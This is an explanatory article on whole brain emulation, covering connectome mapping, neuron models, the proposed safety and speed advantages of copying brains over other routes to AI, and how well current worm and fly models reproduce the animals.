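# Is copying the brain a safer or faster route to machine intelligence?

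## What does copying a brain mean, and what is it compared with?

Whole brain emulation means trying to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its inner workings at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Existing work covers worms, flies, young fish and small pieces of mouse and human brain. The approach interests people who think about artificial intelligence because the human brain is the one thing everyone agrees has general intelligence, so a good enough copy running on a computer would be a machine of human ability. The AI industry instead trains large artificial neural networks on data. Other methods fall in between, taking ideas or wiring from brains without copying any particular one.

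Advocates of brain-based methods have claimed that these methods would be safer or faster, or would produce more robust machines. "Safer", "faster" and "more robust" each have several meanings, and an argument that holds for one meaning may not hold for another.

### What there is to copy

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a brain. A typical neuron adds up its electrical input and fires a spike when the total passes a threshold. The spike is a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that runs along a fibre to other cells. At a synapse, the contact point with another cell, the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Some neurons, including many in the first stages of a fly's vision, never spike and instead signal with voltages that vary continuously.

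A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a 2026 overview from the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle. The human brain has more than 100 trillion connections, according to *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the McGovern Institute's collection of views from brain researchers at MIT.

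A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers usually make one by chemically fixing a dead brain, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging the slices with an electron microscope. One of the largest complete examples covers the central nervous system of a single male fruit fly. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) uses a processed version of this map with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million one-way links between them. The links contain 124 million synapses, an average of about five each.

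Even a perfect map of this kind leaves a lot out. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells but captures little of their chemistry, such as which transmitter a neuron releases and which receptors are on the other side of the synapse, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation*, a long survey of the field. That chemistry governs how strong a synapse is and how easily a cell fires. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information, because scientists have long known the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* and still cannot emulate its brain activity.

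Wiring also changes during life. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and some appear while others vanish. Learning and memory depend on these changes, which are called plasticity. A connectome records the wiring only at the moment of death. A frozen model, which keeps every connection strength fixed from then on, can respond to the world but cannot learn from it.

### The routes to machine intelligence

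In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the applied physicist Daniel Eth describes the usual three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The first is de novo AI, built without copying a brain. The second is AI that uses certain key features of the brain's design, and the third is emulation of one particular human. Connectome-constrained networks, which scarcely existed when Eth wrote, belong between the second and third.

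| Route | What it takes from a brain | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | At most the loose idea of a network of simple units | Engineering, and training on data |
| Brain-inspired AI | Principles, circuit designs or brain recordings | Engineering, and training on data |
| Connectome-constrained network | The measured wiring of a nervous system | Assumptions about cells; connection strengths often learned in training |
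| Whole brain emulation | Wiring, cell properties, connection strengths and plasticity | A simulated or robotic body and surroundings |

The meaning of "de novo" AI has changed. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mathematical approach that works from first principles. He thought it desirable because it would probably force programmers to understand deeply what they were making. Today's leading systems don't fit that description well. Engineers choose the network's layout and the training data, and an automatic procedure then sets billions of numbers. Readers of older comparisons therefore need to check which kind of de novo AI the author meant.

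Brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom and Eth call "neuromorphic" (a word also used for chips whose circuits work somewhat like neurons), is the loosest category. Bostrom pictured programmers borrowing a few of the brain's computational principles and skipping the messy biology. The principles already listed in 2014 were that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from reward and that it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. De novo AI now uses all of them, so the boundary between the two categories depends partly on how much borrowing counts as brain-inspired.

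It is more useful to sort what researchers borrow from the brain by level. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a brain solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. At these levels, respectively, a researcher might try to infer what goals a brain's learning serves, train an AI system to represent images as a monkey's visual cortex does, or model the cells themselves. Mineault and colleagues warn that detailed cell-level models of a whole brain are probably many years away and inefficient to run, while a model of the goals or procedures alone may omit whatever detail makes brains robust.

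Two examples of connectome-constrained networks use fly wiring for opposite purposes. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) wanted to know what the fly's own neurons do. They built a network of 45,669 model neurons, of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from measured wiring. They did not know how excitable each cell type was or how strong a single synapse was, so they set these 734 values by training the network to detect motion in video. Then they compared the model neurons with recordings from living flies. They had not used these recordings in training.

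Cho and colleagues used a fly's wiring to build networks for tasks no fly performs. They kept the map of which neuron connects to which, discarded the synapse counts, and learned a new strength for each connection. One model adds whole numbers up to a total of 100, and another describes touches to a leg using a 100-word English vocabulary. These networks keep only the layout of the fly's nervous system, not what that fly had learned, so they are closer to brain-inspired AI than to emulation.

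Eth uses "emulation" to mean a copy of a specific person. Eth places a model of a generic human brain, which resembles no individual, between brain-inspired AI and emulation.

### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the report that shaped the modern programme, distinguishes emulation from simulation, and the emulation literature follows it, though the words mean much the same in everyday speech. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes. The term comes from computing, where an emulator of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, recreates the machine's instruction set and timing and so runs the old software unmodified.

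Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction in symbols. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at step *t*, and *I* the input reaching it. One rule, *f*, gives the next state, and another, *g*, gives the output:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A model has a state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same as the brain's rule *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out models whose outputs match the brain's only because of how *G* was chosen.

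No copy of a brain would meet a strict standard of matching the original exactly over time. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy will still diverge from the original, but only by behaving in ways the original itself might have.

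Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. The language model fails because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have written the same pages. Max Schons, who led the work on that survey, told the Allen Institute that large language models are, "in a sense", brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

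A robot succeeds if it reaches the food, but reaching the food is weak evidence that a fly has been emulated, because a simple program could do that too. The relevant test is therefore whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes this argument against a company's announcement of March 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues also set an entry requirement. They grade models on several dimensions, including wiring, cell types, plasticity and timing, and count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the entry requirement is a candidate emulation, and its accuracy is measured separately.

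In the debate that *Duplicating the Brain* takes up, some philosophers hold that a machine must duplicate the brain's causal powers to be conscious, and that computing the same functions may not be enough. David Chalmers, on the other side, argues that someone whose neurons were replaced one by one with digital chips would notice no change in experience. For completeness, Sandberg and Bostrom include consciousness and personal identity among their success criteria, but they call both poorly understood and hard to test, and they concentrate on criteria concerning a brain's structure, activity and behaviour.

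### The 2008 roadmap and its founding idea

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where both worked. Its aim was "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain", and it set out the technologies this would require and estimated when they might be ready. Its reasons for trying included neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable minds and back-up copies of individual people, but not making AI safer. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed easier alignment of machines with human values among people's hopes for the field.

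Brain emulation is based on the idea that one might copy a brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is from knowing how it is organised and how its parts respond to signals. They hypothesise that emulation needs only the second kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Intelligence would then emerge from the running model, even if nobody could explain it. Bostrom later wrote that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Sandberg and Bostrom also saw an advantage in having a known target, since nobody had a clear measure of how far other kinds of AI were from success.

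Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that researchers would need some theory to recognise which data matter, and some grasp of higher-level brain function to tell whether the model is working. The idea also depends on what they call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, fine structure matters only through its summary effects. Computers have this property, so one can emulate a chip by its bits while ignoring its electric currents, but turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains also lack it.

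How much work a copy would take depends on how much detail it needs. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought the necessary level lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels, transmitters and other chemicals inside each cell. Two participants thought that less detail might be enough, and two thought that a first emulation might have to include the arrangement of protein complexes.

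An emulation can also succeed to different degrees. A species-generic emulation would show the full range of normal human behaviour and learning without reproducing any particular person. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. An argument that relies on copying a kind and careful person applies only to an individual emulation, or something close to it.

### Faster, safer, more robust

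"Faster" most often means arriving sooner, which depends on what has to arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two definitions. A generic human emulation and a copy of a specific person could likewise arrive at quite different times.

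"Faster" can also describe how quickly a finished machine thinks. Software does not have to run at the speed of living cells, and Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulated people might typically think about 1,000 times faster than biological ones, and sometimes a million times faster or more. The speed depends on hardware. The Allen Institute's overview supposes that running one human brain would take something like an entire data centre, and a model without enough computing power would run slower than a living brain.

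Speed can also mean "take-off", the rate at which machines improve once they exist. People who expect emulations to think quickly may also expect them to take off slowly, because a brain's tangled design is hard to improve, and they count both as points in favour of emulation.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes three safety claims for emulation: take-off would be slow, emulations would inherit human values, and people would understand their performance better, having long experience of human minds. An emulation could have good values without being predictable, or the reverse. A copy of a cruel person would be fairly predictable but have bad values, while a copy of a kind person might become hard to predict once somebody had altered it. Human values are also mixed. Mineault and colleagues, who want AI to learn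 from brains, point out that our species wages war and is easy to manipulate, and they recommend copying selected abilities rather than everything. Bostrom's own ranking, which puts brain-inspired AI last for safety, depends mainly on whether its builders would understand what they had made.

"Safer" can also mean failing less often. Mineault and colleagues use a framework from the AI company DeepMind that separates three engineering problems. Specification is getting a system to pursue what people want. Assurance is being able to check that it does. Robustness is behaving safely when it receives unexpected input. A self-driving car could have the goals its makers intended and still crash because it misread a sign.

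"Robustness" also has several meanings. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a review of the technical literature, found the concept "ill-defined", with some research addressing inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead a model and other research addressing natural disturbances. Neuroscientists more often mean tolerance of damage, such as the loss of cells. Eth uses something like that sense in arguing that small mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable because brains withstand small perturbations. In discussions of advanced AI, the concern is often whether a system that learns or modifies itself will keep the same goals. Eth calls this danger "value drift" and thinks that emulations would try to avoid it. Robustness in one of these senses may reveal little about robustness in another. An elderly man who has lost many neurons may still hold a conversation but be fooled by a forged letter, and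 neither fact helps much in predicting what he would care about after a subjective century as an emulation.

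## How would a whole brain be scanned and turned into a running model?

If people can copy a brain without understanding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped, the job is mostly measurement. For every neuron, they need the numbers that let a computer calculate what that neuron will do next. The usual plan is to record activity while the animal is alive, map the brain's structure after its death, build a model from the map, and adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings. Microscopes can now map small brains, but most of the other numbers the model needs are not in the map, and much of the effort goes into measuring, inferring or guessing them.

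### Recording activity in the living brain

Researchers record the brain's activity before mapping it, because the mapping destroys the brain. They use some of the recordings to set the unknown values in the model and hold the rest back to test the model.

Calcium imaging is the main way to follow many neurons at once. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically modify neurons to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this method has covered about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about a million neurons in mouse cortex. But one common version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its full brightness and 150 to fade by half, so the spikes of a fast-firing neuron blur together.

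Electrodes time individual spikes precisely but record only the hundreds or few thousand neurons beside them. Voltage imaging, a newer method, uses molecules that respond directly to a neuron's voltage. It needs strong light that damages cells, so sessions usually last minutes. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300.

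Passive recording is also a weak way to learn which neurons affect which, because two neurons that always fire together may drive one another or share an input. Researchers can tell these cases apart with optogenetics, in which they add light-sensitive channels to chosen neurons, switch those neurons on or off with light, and see which others respond. Identifying the right model takes far less data from these experiments than from passive recording.

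Light scatters in brain tissue, which makes it hard to record neurons deep in a mammal's brain. Even the best microscopes can image little more than a millimetre into a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain appears permanently out of reach. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from the structure of dead tissue.

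### Fixing, slicing and imaging

Technicians flush preservative chemicals through the brain as the animal dies, then remove the brain and cut it up. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Tracing these structures requires images with a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres, but an ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

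Electron microscopes avoid that limit by using electrons instead of light. Technicians stain the cell membranes with a heavy metal such as osmium. They then either cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one, or repeatedly image the face of a block and shave off a thin layer. The images show the outline of every cell but little of its chemistry.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its fine detail. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. After sixteen-fold expansion, a detail 16 nanometres across measures 256 nanometres, which a light microscope can resolve. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark chosen proteins in the same piece of tissue. Researchers using LICONN, a version published in 2025, traced neurons in mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately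 as with electron microscopy. They could also tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and see some gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy usually misses.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| How it resolves synapses | Electrons in place of light | Swollen tissue under a light microscope |
| Finest detail | Below 10 nm | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) |
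| Sustained speed of one machine | 100–200 million voxels a second on the best multi-beam systems | About 17 million a second (LICONN, on a standard microscope) |
| Proteins it can identify | One or two per section, with special labels | About 20, over repeated rounds of staining |
| Track record | Nearly every synapse-level connectome so far | Small volumes of mouse brain |

Each LICONN voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) covers about 2.4 times the volume of the 10-nanometre cubes assumed for the electron microscopes, so the gap in tissue imaged per hour is smaller than the gap in voxels imaged per hour. LICONN's inventors also used a standard microscope that was not built for speed. The strongest argument for using expansion in emulation is that it shows some of the chemistry a model needs. But nobody has used it at synaptic detail on anything near a whole mammalian brain, and swelling large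 pieces of tissue without distorting them is still an unsolved problem.

### Tracing neurons and proofreading the result

Software then has to work out which voxels belong to which neuron. A one-millimetre stretch of axon passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. If the software made a mistake on average only once in every 50,000 images, about 63% of such stretches would still contain at least one. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two separate neurons. Merge errors are especially harmful to a model because they create connections that never existed.

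People correct these mistakes by hand. Proofreaders made more than a million edits to finish about 1,500 neurons in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or more than 650 edits per neuron (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, 2025). This is why a Wellcome Trust estimate for a whole mouse brain, described in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, put proofreading at billions of dollars and imaging at only a few hundred million. Published connectomes still contain errors because correcting every one is intractable, according to *Autoproof* (2025), so teams work until the map reaches a chosen level of completeness. Autoproof is software trained on past corrections, and in the male fruit fly's nervous system it could deliver 90% of the value of a proofreading workflow at 80% lower cost.

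PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research and its partners, addresses the same bottleneck in mouse tissue. It finds short segments of neurons and generates many possible ways to join them. A separate network that processes a larger region then scores whether each assembled shape looks like a real neuron. In mouse cortex, this cut axon-tracing errors about tenfold and raised proofreaders' output by up to 84 times compared with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

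A lot of proofreading remains. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced its errors by a further 4.4%. They equate this to saving 157 years of one expert's work on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 3,600 person-years, compared with 33 for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. They still describe proofreading as the slowest step and whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach".

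Protein barcodes give the software evidence other than shape. In PRISM, Park and colleagues' method, researchers inject a mouse's brain with viruses that carry the genes for 18 protein tags. Each neuron picks up a random subset of the tags and fills itself with them, including its finest branches. The researchers then expand the tissue and stain for the tags over several rounds. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing. PATHFINDER needs continuous images, but barcodes allowed Park and colleagues to reconnect neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. Barcodes also made the average distance traced without error eight times longer. E11 Bio (2025), the research organisation that led the work, hopes that such maps will help people build "safe, brain-inspired AI".

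The eightfold gain is relative to tracing with a single fluorescent label, not to electron microscopy, and the viruses labelled only some of the neurons. Eighteen tags allow at most 262,144 combinations. In a mouse brain with 70 million neurons, about 270 would share each combination on average, so the software would still need shape and position to tell them apart. Delivery is harder to fix, since the better viruses given through the bloodstream reach 5–20% of the brain's cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Barcoding a person would mean altering the genes of nearly every neuron while the person was alive.

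### From a traced neuron to a model neuron

Tracing a neuron shows its shape and which neurons it connects to, but a modeller also has to know whether it excites or inhibits them. That depends on the chemical it releases and on the receptors that detect it. Software can often predict the chemical from electron microscope images of the neuron's synapses. When Shiu and colleagues modelled a whole fly brain in 2024, they used such predictions to mark each connection as exciting or inhibiting. They treated neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as exciting, although these chemicals also have slower and more varied effects.

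The modeller then chooses equations for the cell. The simplest in wide use describe a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no shape and only one voltage, *V*:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *E*) + *R* *I*(*t*)

Here *E* is the resting voltage, *I*(*t*) is the current arriving through synapses, *R* is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes, sending input to the neurons it connects to, and *V* returns to a reset value.

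Suppose a neuron rests 20 millivolts (mV) below its threshold and 30 of its synapses act at once. If each synapse adds 0.5 mV, the voltage rises by 15 mV and the neuron stays silent. If each adds 1 mV, it rises by 30 mV and the neuron fires. The connectome is the same in both cases because it gives the number of synapses but not their strength. A model that assumed 0.5 mV when the true value was 1 mV would miss the spike, and the error would spread because one neuron's spikes are other neurons' input.

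Timing also matters because the neuron's voltage leaks away. If the time constant is 20 milliseconds and each synapse adds 0.5 mV, the 40 synapses could act in two groups of 20 that are 20 milliseconds apart. The first group adds 10 mV, but only 3.7 mV remains when the second group adds another 10 mV. The total of 13.7 mV is too little to fire the neuron, so a wrong delay in the model can silence a neuron even if the synapse count is correct.

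Shiu and colleagues dealt with these unknowns by giving every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay, and multiplying every synapse count by one global constant, which corresponds to the 0.5 mV in the example (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). They adjusted the constant until activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. Their model predicted a good deal about feeding and grooming, which suggests that synapse counts carry much of the information in a fly, whose wiring varies little between individuals.

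More detailed models restore the cell's shape. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into short segments, each with its own voltage *V*ᵢ:

*C* d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −Σₖ *g*ₖ(*V*ᵢ − *E*ₖ) + Σⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ(*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ) + *I*ᵢ

*C* is the segment's capacity to store charge. The first sum covers the types of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Each type has a conductance *g*ₖ, which changes with voltage, and a voltage *E*ₖ at which its current stops. The second sum is the current flowing in from neighbouring segments, and *I*ᵢ is the input from synapses on that segment. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the ion-channel part in 1952 from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre.

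In such a model the position of a synapse matters. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local spike there, while the same inputs scattered over the cell would not. A single-voltage model cannot reproduce this. Modellers sometimes use thousands of compartments, although two to five may be enough in many cases. The extra realism requires more data as well as more computing, because the modeller must know how many channels of each type are in each segment. Simulating every atom would not avoid this problem, since such simulations cover a few millionths of a second at most.

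Researchers disagree on how much of this detail a brain emulation needs. Some think recordings of activity are enough, while others insist on accurate biophysics, according to Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute.

### What the wiring map leaves out

| Missing from a wiring map | What it affects | What modellers usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | How far one spike moves the next neuron's voltage | Multiply the synapse count by a fitted constant |
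| Delay at each synapse | Whether inputs arrive together | Assume one value for all |
| Ion channels | How easily a neuron fires, and in what pattern | Assume typical values, or fit them to electrode recordings |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides, chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons | Feeding, sleep, aggression, learning | Mostly leave them out |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Neurons' activity, to an unknown extent | Mostly leave them out |
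| Rules of plasticity | How the brain learns | Freeze the connection strengths |

Where recordings exist, researchers fit the missing numbers to them. They once did this by hand but now use automatic searches and, increasingly, the gradient-based methods that train artificial neural networks. However, different settings can produce identical activity. Given the same synaptic input, the neuron from the earlier example, with synapses of 1 mV and a threshold 20 mV above rest, fires at the same moments as one with synapses of 0.5 mV and a threshold 10 mV above rest. Recordings of their spikes alone could not tell them apart. Injecting the same known current into each would distinguish them, because the neuron with the lower threshold would fire first.

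Another approach is to train the model on a task, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with their fly-vision network. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) objects that parameter values found this way depend on the assumed task and may need refitting when the task changes. Researchers must also know what a circuit is for, which weakens the hope of copying a brain without understanding it.

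Kording and colleagues propose reading the missing values from the tissue itself, using a machine-learning system they call a compiler. It would take detailed images of a synapse or a piece of neuron, including its molecules, and estimate strength, timing and excitability, with a measure of uncertainty. Larger synapses are reliably stronger in one region of mouse cortex, which is some evidence that this could work. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some that look normal are silent.

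To train the compiler, researchers would have to stimulate pieces of living tissue, measure their responses, and then image the same pieces in molecular detail. Kording and colleagues think the data would have to cover hundreds of types and states of synapse and cell, each under several kinds of disturbance, and they acknowledge that no such dataset exists. The dataset would need to cover only the components, not whole circuits, so the slowness of recording need not limit the size of brain they could eventually model. They suggest testing the method first on the retina, since its input is light and its output is spikes, and they accept that the programme fails if it cannot work there. For a human brain, no other available method could supply most of the missing values.

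### Why the rules of learning are the hardest part

A compiler of this kind would mainly describe how a neuron responds now, but a brain also changes over several timescales. Signals pass in milliseconds. For the next few seconds, recent use makes a synapse temporarily weaker or stronger. Over minutes and hours, learning changes its strength for longer, and over days and weeks synapses appear and disappear. Even the leading model of the whole *C. elegans* worm still has fixed connections, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

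Researchers have equations for learning. A common one strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weakens it when the order is reversed. It is based on laboratory experiments in which scientists stimulated cells in regular patterns, and it does not account for the effects of bursts or firing rate. Nobody knows whether this equation or its more elaborate successors would hold for a week of irregular activity in a living brain.

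The obvious way to learn how a synapse changes would be to measure it, record everything that reaches it while the animal lives for another day, and then measure it again. Neither kind of microscopy allows this, because imaging at that resolution destroys the tissue. A scan may show that a synapse is large, but not whether it grew yesterday or has been that size for ten years, or what would make it shrink. Researchers can follow neurons in a dish over time, but those neurons may not change as they would in a brain.

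The LessWrong essay compares three ways to learn the rules by which the brain's wiring changes. Its author dismisses working backwards from coarse brain scans, since each measurement averages thousands of neurons or more. A better method would be to grow many similar neurons, stimulate them in known ways, and destroy different ones at different times to read their molecular state. Together, these readings would approximate how a single neuron changes over time. The third option is to simulate the molecules in a synapse and derive the rules from the simulation. Nobody knows how many measurements either of these two approaches would need. The author expects that most of this work would need to be done only once, because people differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes.

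It is also uncertain how much a small error in these rules would matter. The author argues that it could matter a lot, because antidepressants, sedatives and lost sleep all change memory or mood by altering molecules, whereas people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might then resemble the original person at first and drift later, as someone might after years on a drug. That would undermine any safety argument that relies on the copied person's character. However, the drug evidence does not show that the learning rules alone are so sensitive to error, because sedatives and antidepressants also affect the moment-to-moment signals between neurons.

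### Giving the model a body and testing it

A model brain needs something to respond to. Engineers convert a simulated scene or touch into activity in the model's sensory neurons, and convert the activity of its motor neurons into muscle forces, usually inside a physics simulator built for robotics. The male fly connectome helps with this because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. People disagree about how closely the simulated body must match the original. A close match may matter because a person's motor skills fit their own limbs and hormones continually affect mood. But people who lose a limb or hear through a cochlear implant keep their memories and character.

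The interface to a brain model can also produce behavior that seems to come from the model. Mineault looked into a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026 that appeared to show fly connectomes playing video games. Some had a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, which made the wiring irrelevant.

Researchers therefore have to test a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In ZAPBench, a benchmark based on recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, a model receives 10 seconds of activity and must predict the next 30. Its score is its average error for each neuron. But the recordings contain only one measurement a second, far too few to show spikes, and a purely statistical network could predict them well without reproducing the fish's wiring. Kording and colleagues prefer to test whether a model predicts the effects of giving a drug or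 stimulating particular neurons, using drugs and stimuli left out of the fitting. They want researchers to agree on such tests and register them in advance.

Another proposal is an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it behaves like the real one. For example, a virtual beaver would have to build dams. This would test for a simulation but not an emulation. Human models are hardest to check because recordings from inside human brains are sparse.

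In the web edition of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues say that a "minimal brain emulation" must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish diverse cell types, use at least single-voltage neurons such as the integrate-and-fire kind, and run at the timescale of spikes. For a "whole brain", they require 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, a stricter threshold than in the main report.

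The criteria for a minimal emulation do not require plasticity or neuromodulators. A copy of a human brain without plasticity could meet all of them and still be unable to remember a new colleague's name the next day, so a minimal emulation of a human would not amount to AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

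## How well do today's brain models reproduce the animals they copy?

No published model reproduces everything an animal does, even for animals with the smallest nervous systems. The best-tested fly model predicts much of what happens in the brain when a fly tastes sugar, but a simulated fly running on a complete wiring diagram cannot stand up unaided. The simulated animals that do walk, forage or play video games mostly rely on controllers that engineers wrote or trained, so judging them requires working out how much the copied brain contributes.

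### The worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of its neural connections in 1986.

OpenWorm, an open-source project that volunteers started in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm cell by cell. Its programmers built a detailed model of the body, which swims through simulated fluid by contracting its muscles. In early simulations, though, the swimming rhythm came from a signal that the programmers sent to the muscles, bypassing the model neurons.

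BAAIWorm, published in 2024 by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated body. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of simulated animals, uses it as its example of a worm model. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, mainly those involved in sensing and movement, and models each with many compartments. The team tuned the connection strengths until the model neurons' activity rose and fell together in roughly the pattern recorded from living worms. The virtual worm then zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. However, neurons can be active together for many reasons, so matching this pattern does not show that each model neuron affects the others as it does in the worm.

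In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton used light to activate a worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the rest of its brain responded. The responses often differed from those predicted from the anatomy, partly because worm neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to cells the neurons do not touch. A map of synapses does not show these routes.

The worm's wiring map is still useful. One group treated the wiring as a control system, with touch-sensing neurons as inputs and the 95 body-wall muscles as outputs. They identified a motor neuron called PDB, whose function nobody knew, as important for movement. When they destroyed it with a laser, the worms' body bends changed. Finding an important neuron, though, takes much less information than predicting its activity from moment to moment.

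### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two European projects started with mammals. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 and said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 the project published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Nobody had traced that tissue's wiring, so the team packed realistic neuron shapes into a virtual block and used statistical rules to decide which ones connected. The European Union began funding the much larger Human Brain Project, also Markram's idea, in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its goals and management, and new leaders turned it towards shared databases and software. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, and Blue Brain closed the following year. Both left useful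 tools, but neither emulated any animal's whole brain. Their models needed far more data on real wiring than anyone had.

### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Modellers have measured wiring for far more neurons in the fly than in the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, a map of one adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Where FlyWire overlaps with an earlier partial map from a different fly, the strong connections largely agree, so a model of this fly should apply at least partly to other flies. The main exception is the mushroom body, a centre for learning and remembering smells, whose principal neurons vary a lot between individuals. FlyWire also leaves out the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings.

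In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used an earlier release of this map to simulate 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. The only value they fitted themselves was the constant that converts synapse counts into connection strengths, which was 0.275 millivolts per synapse.

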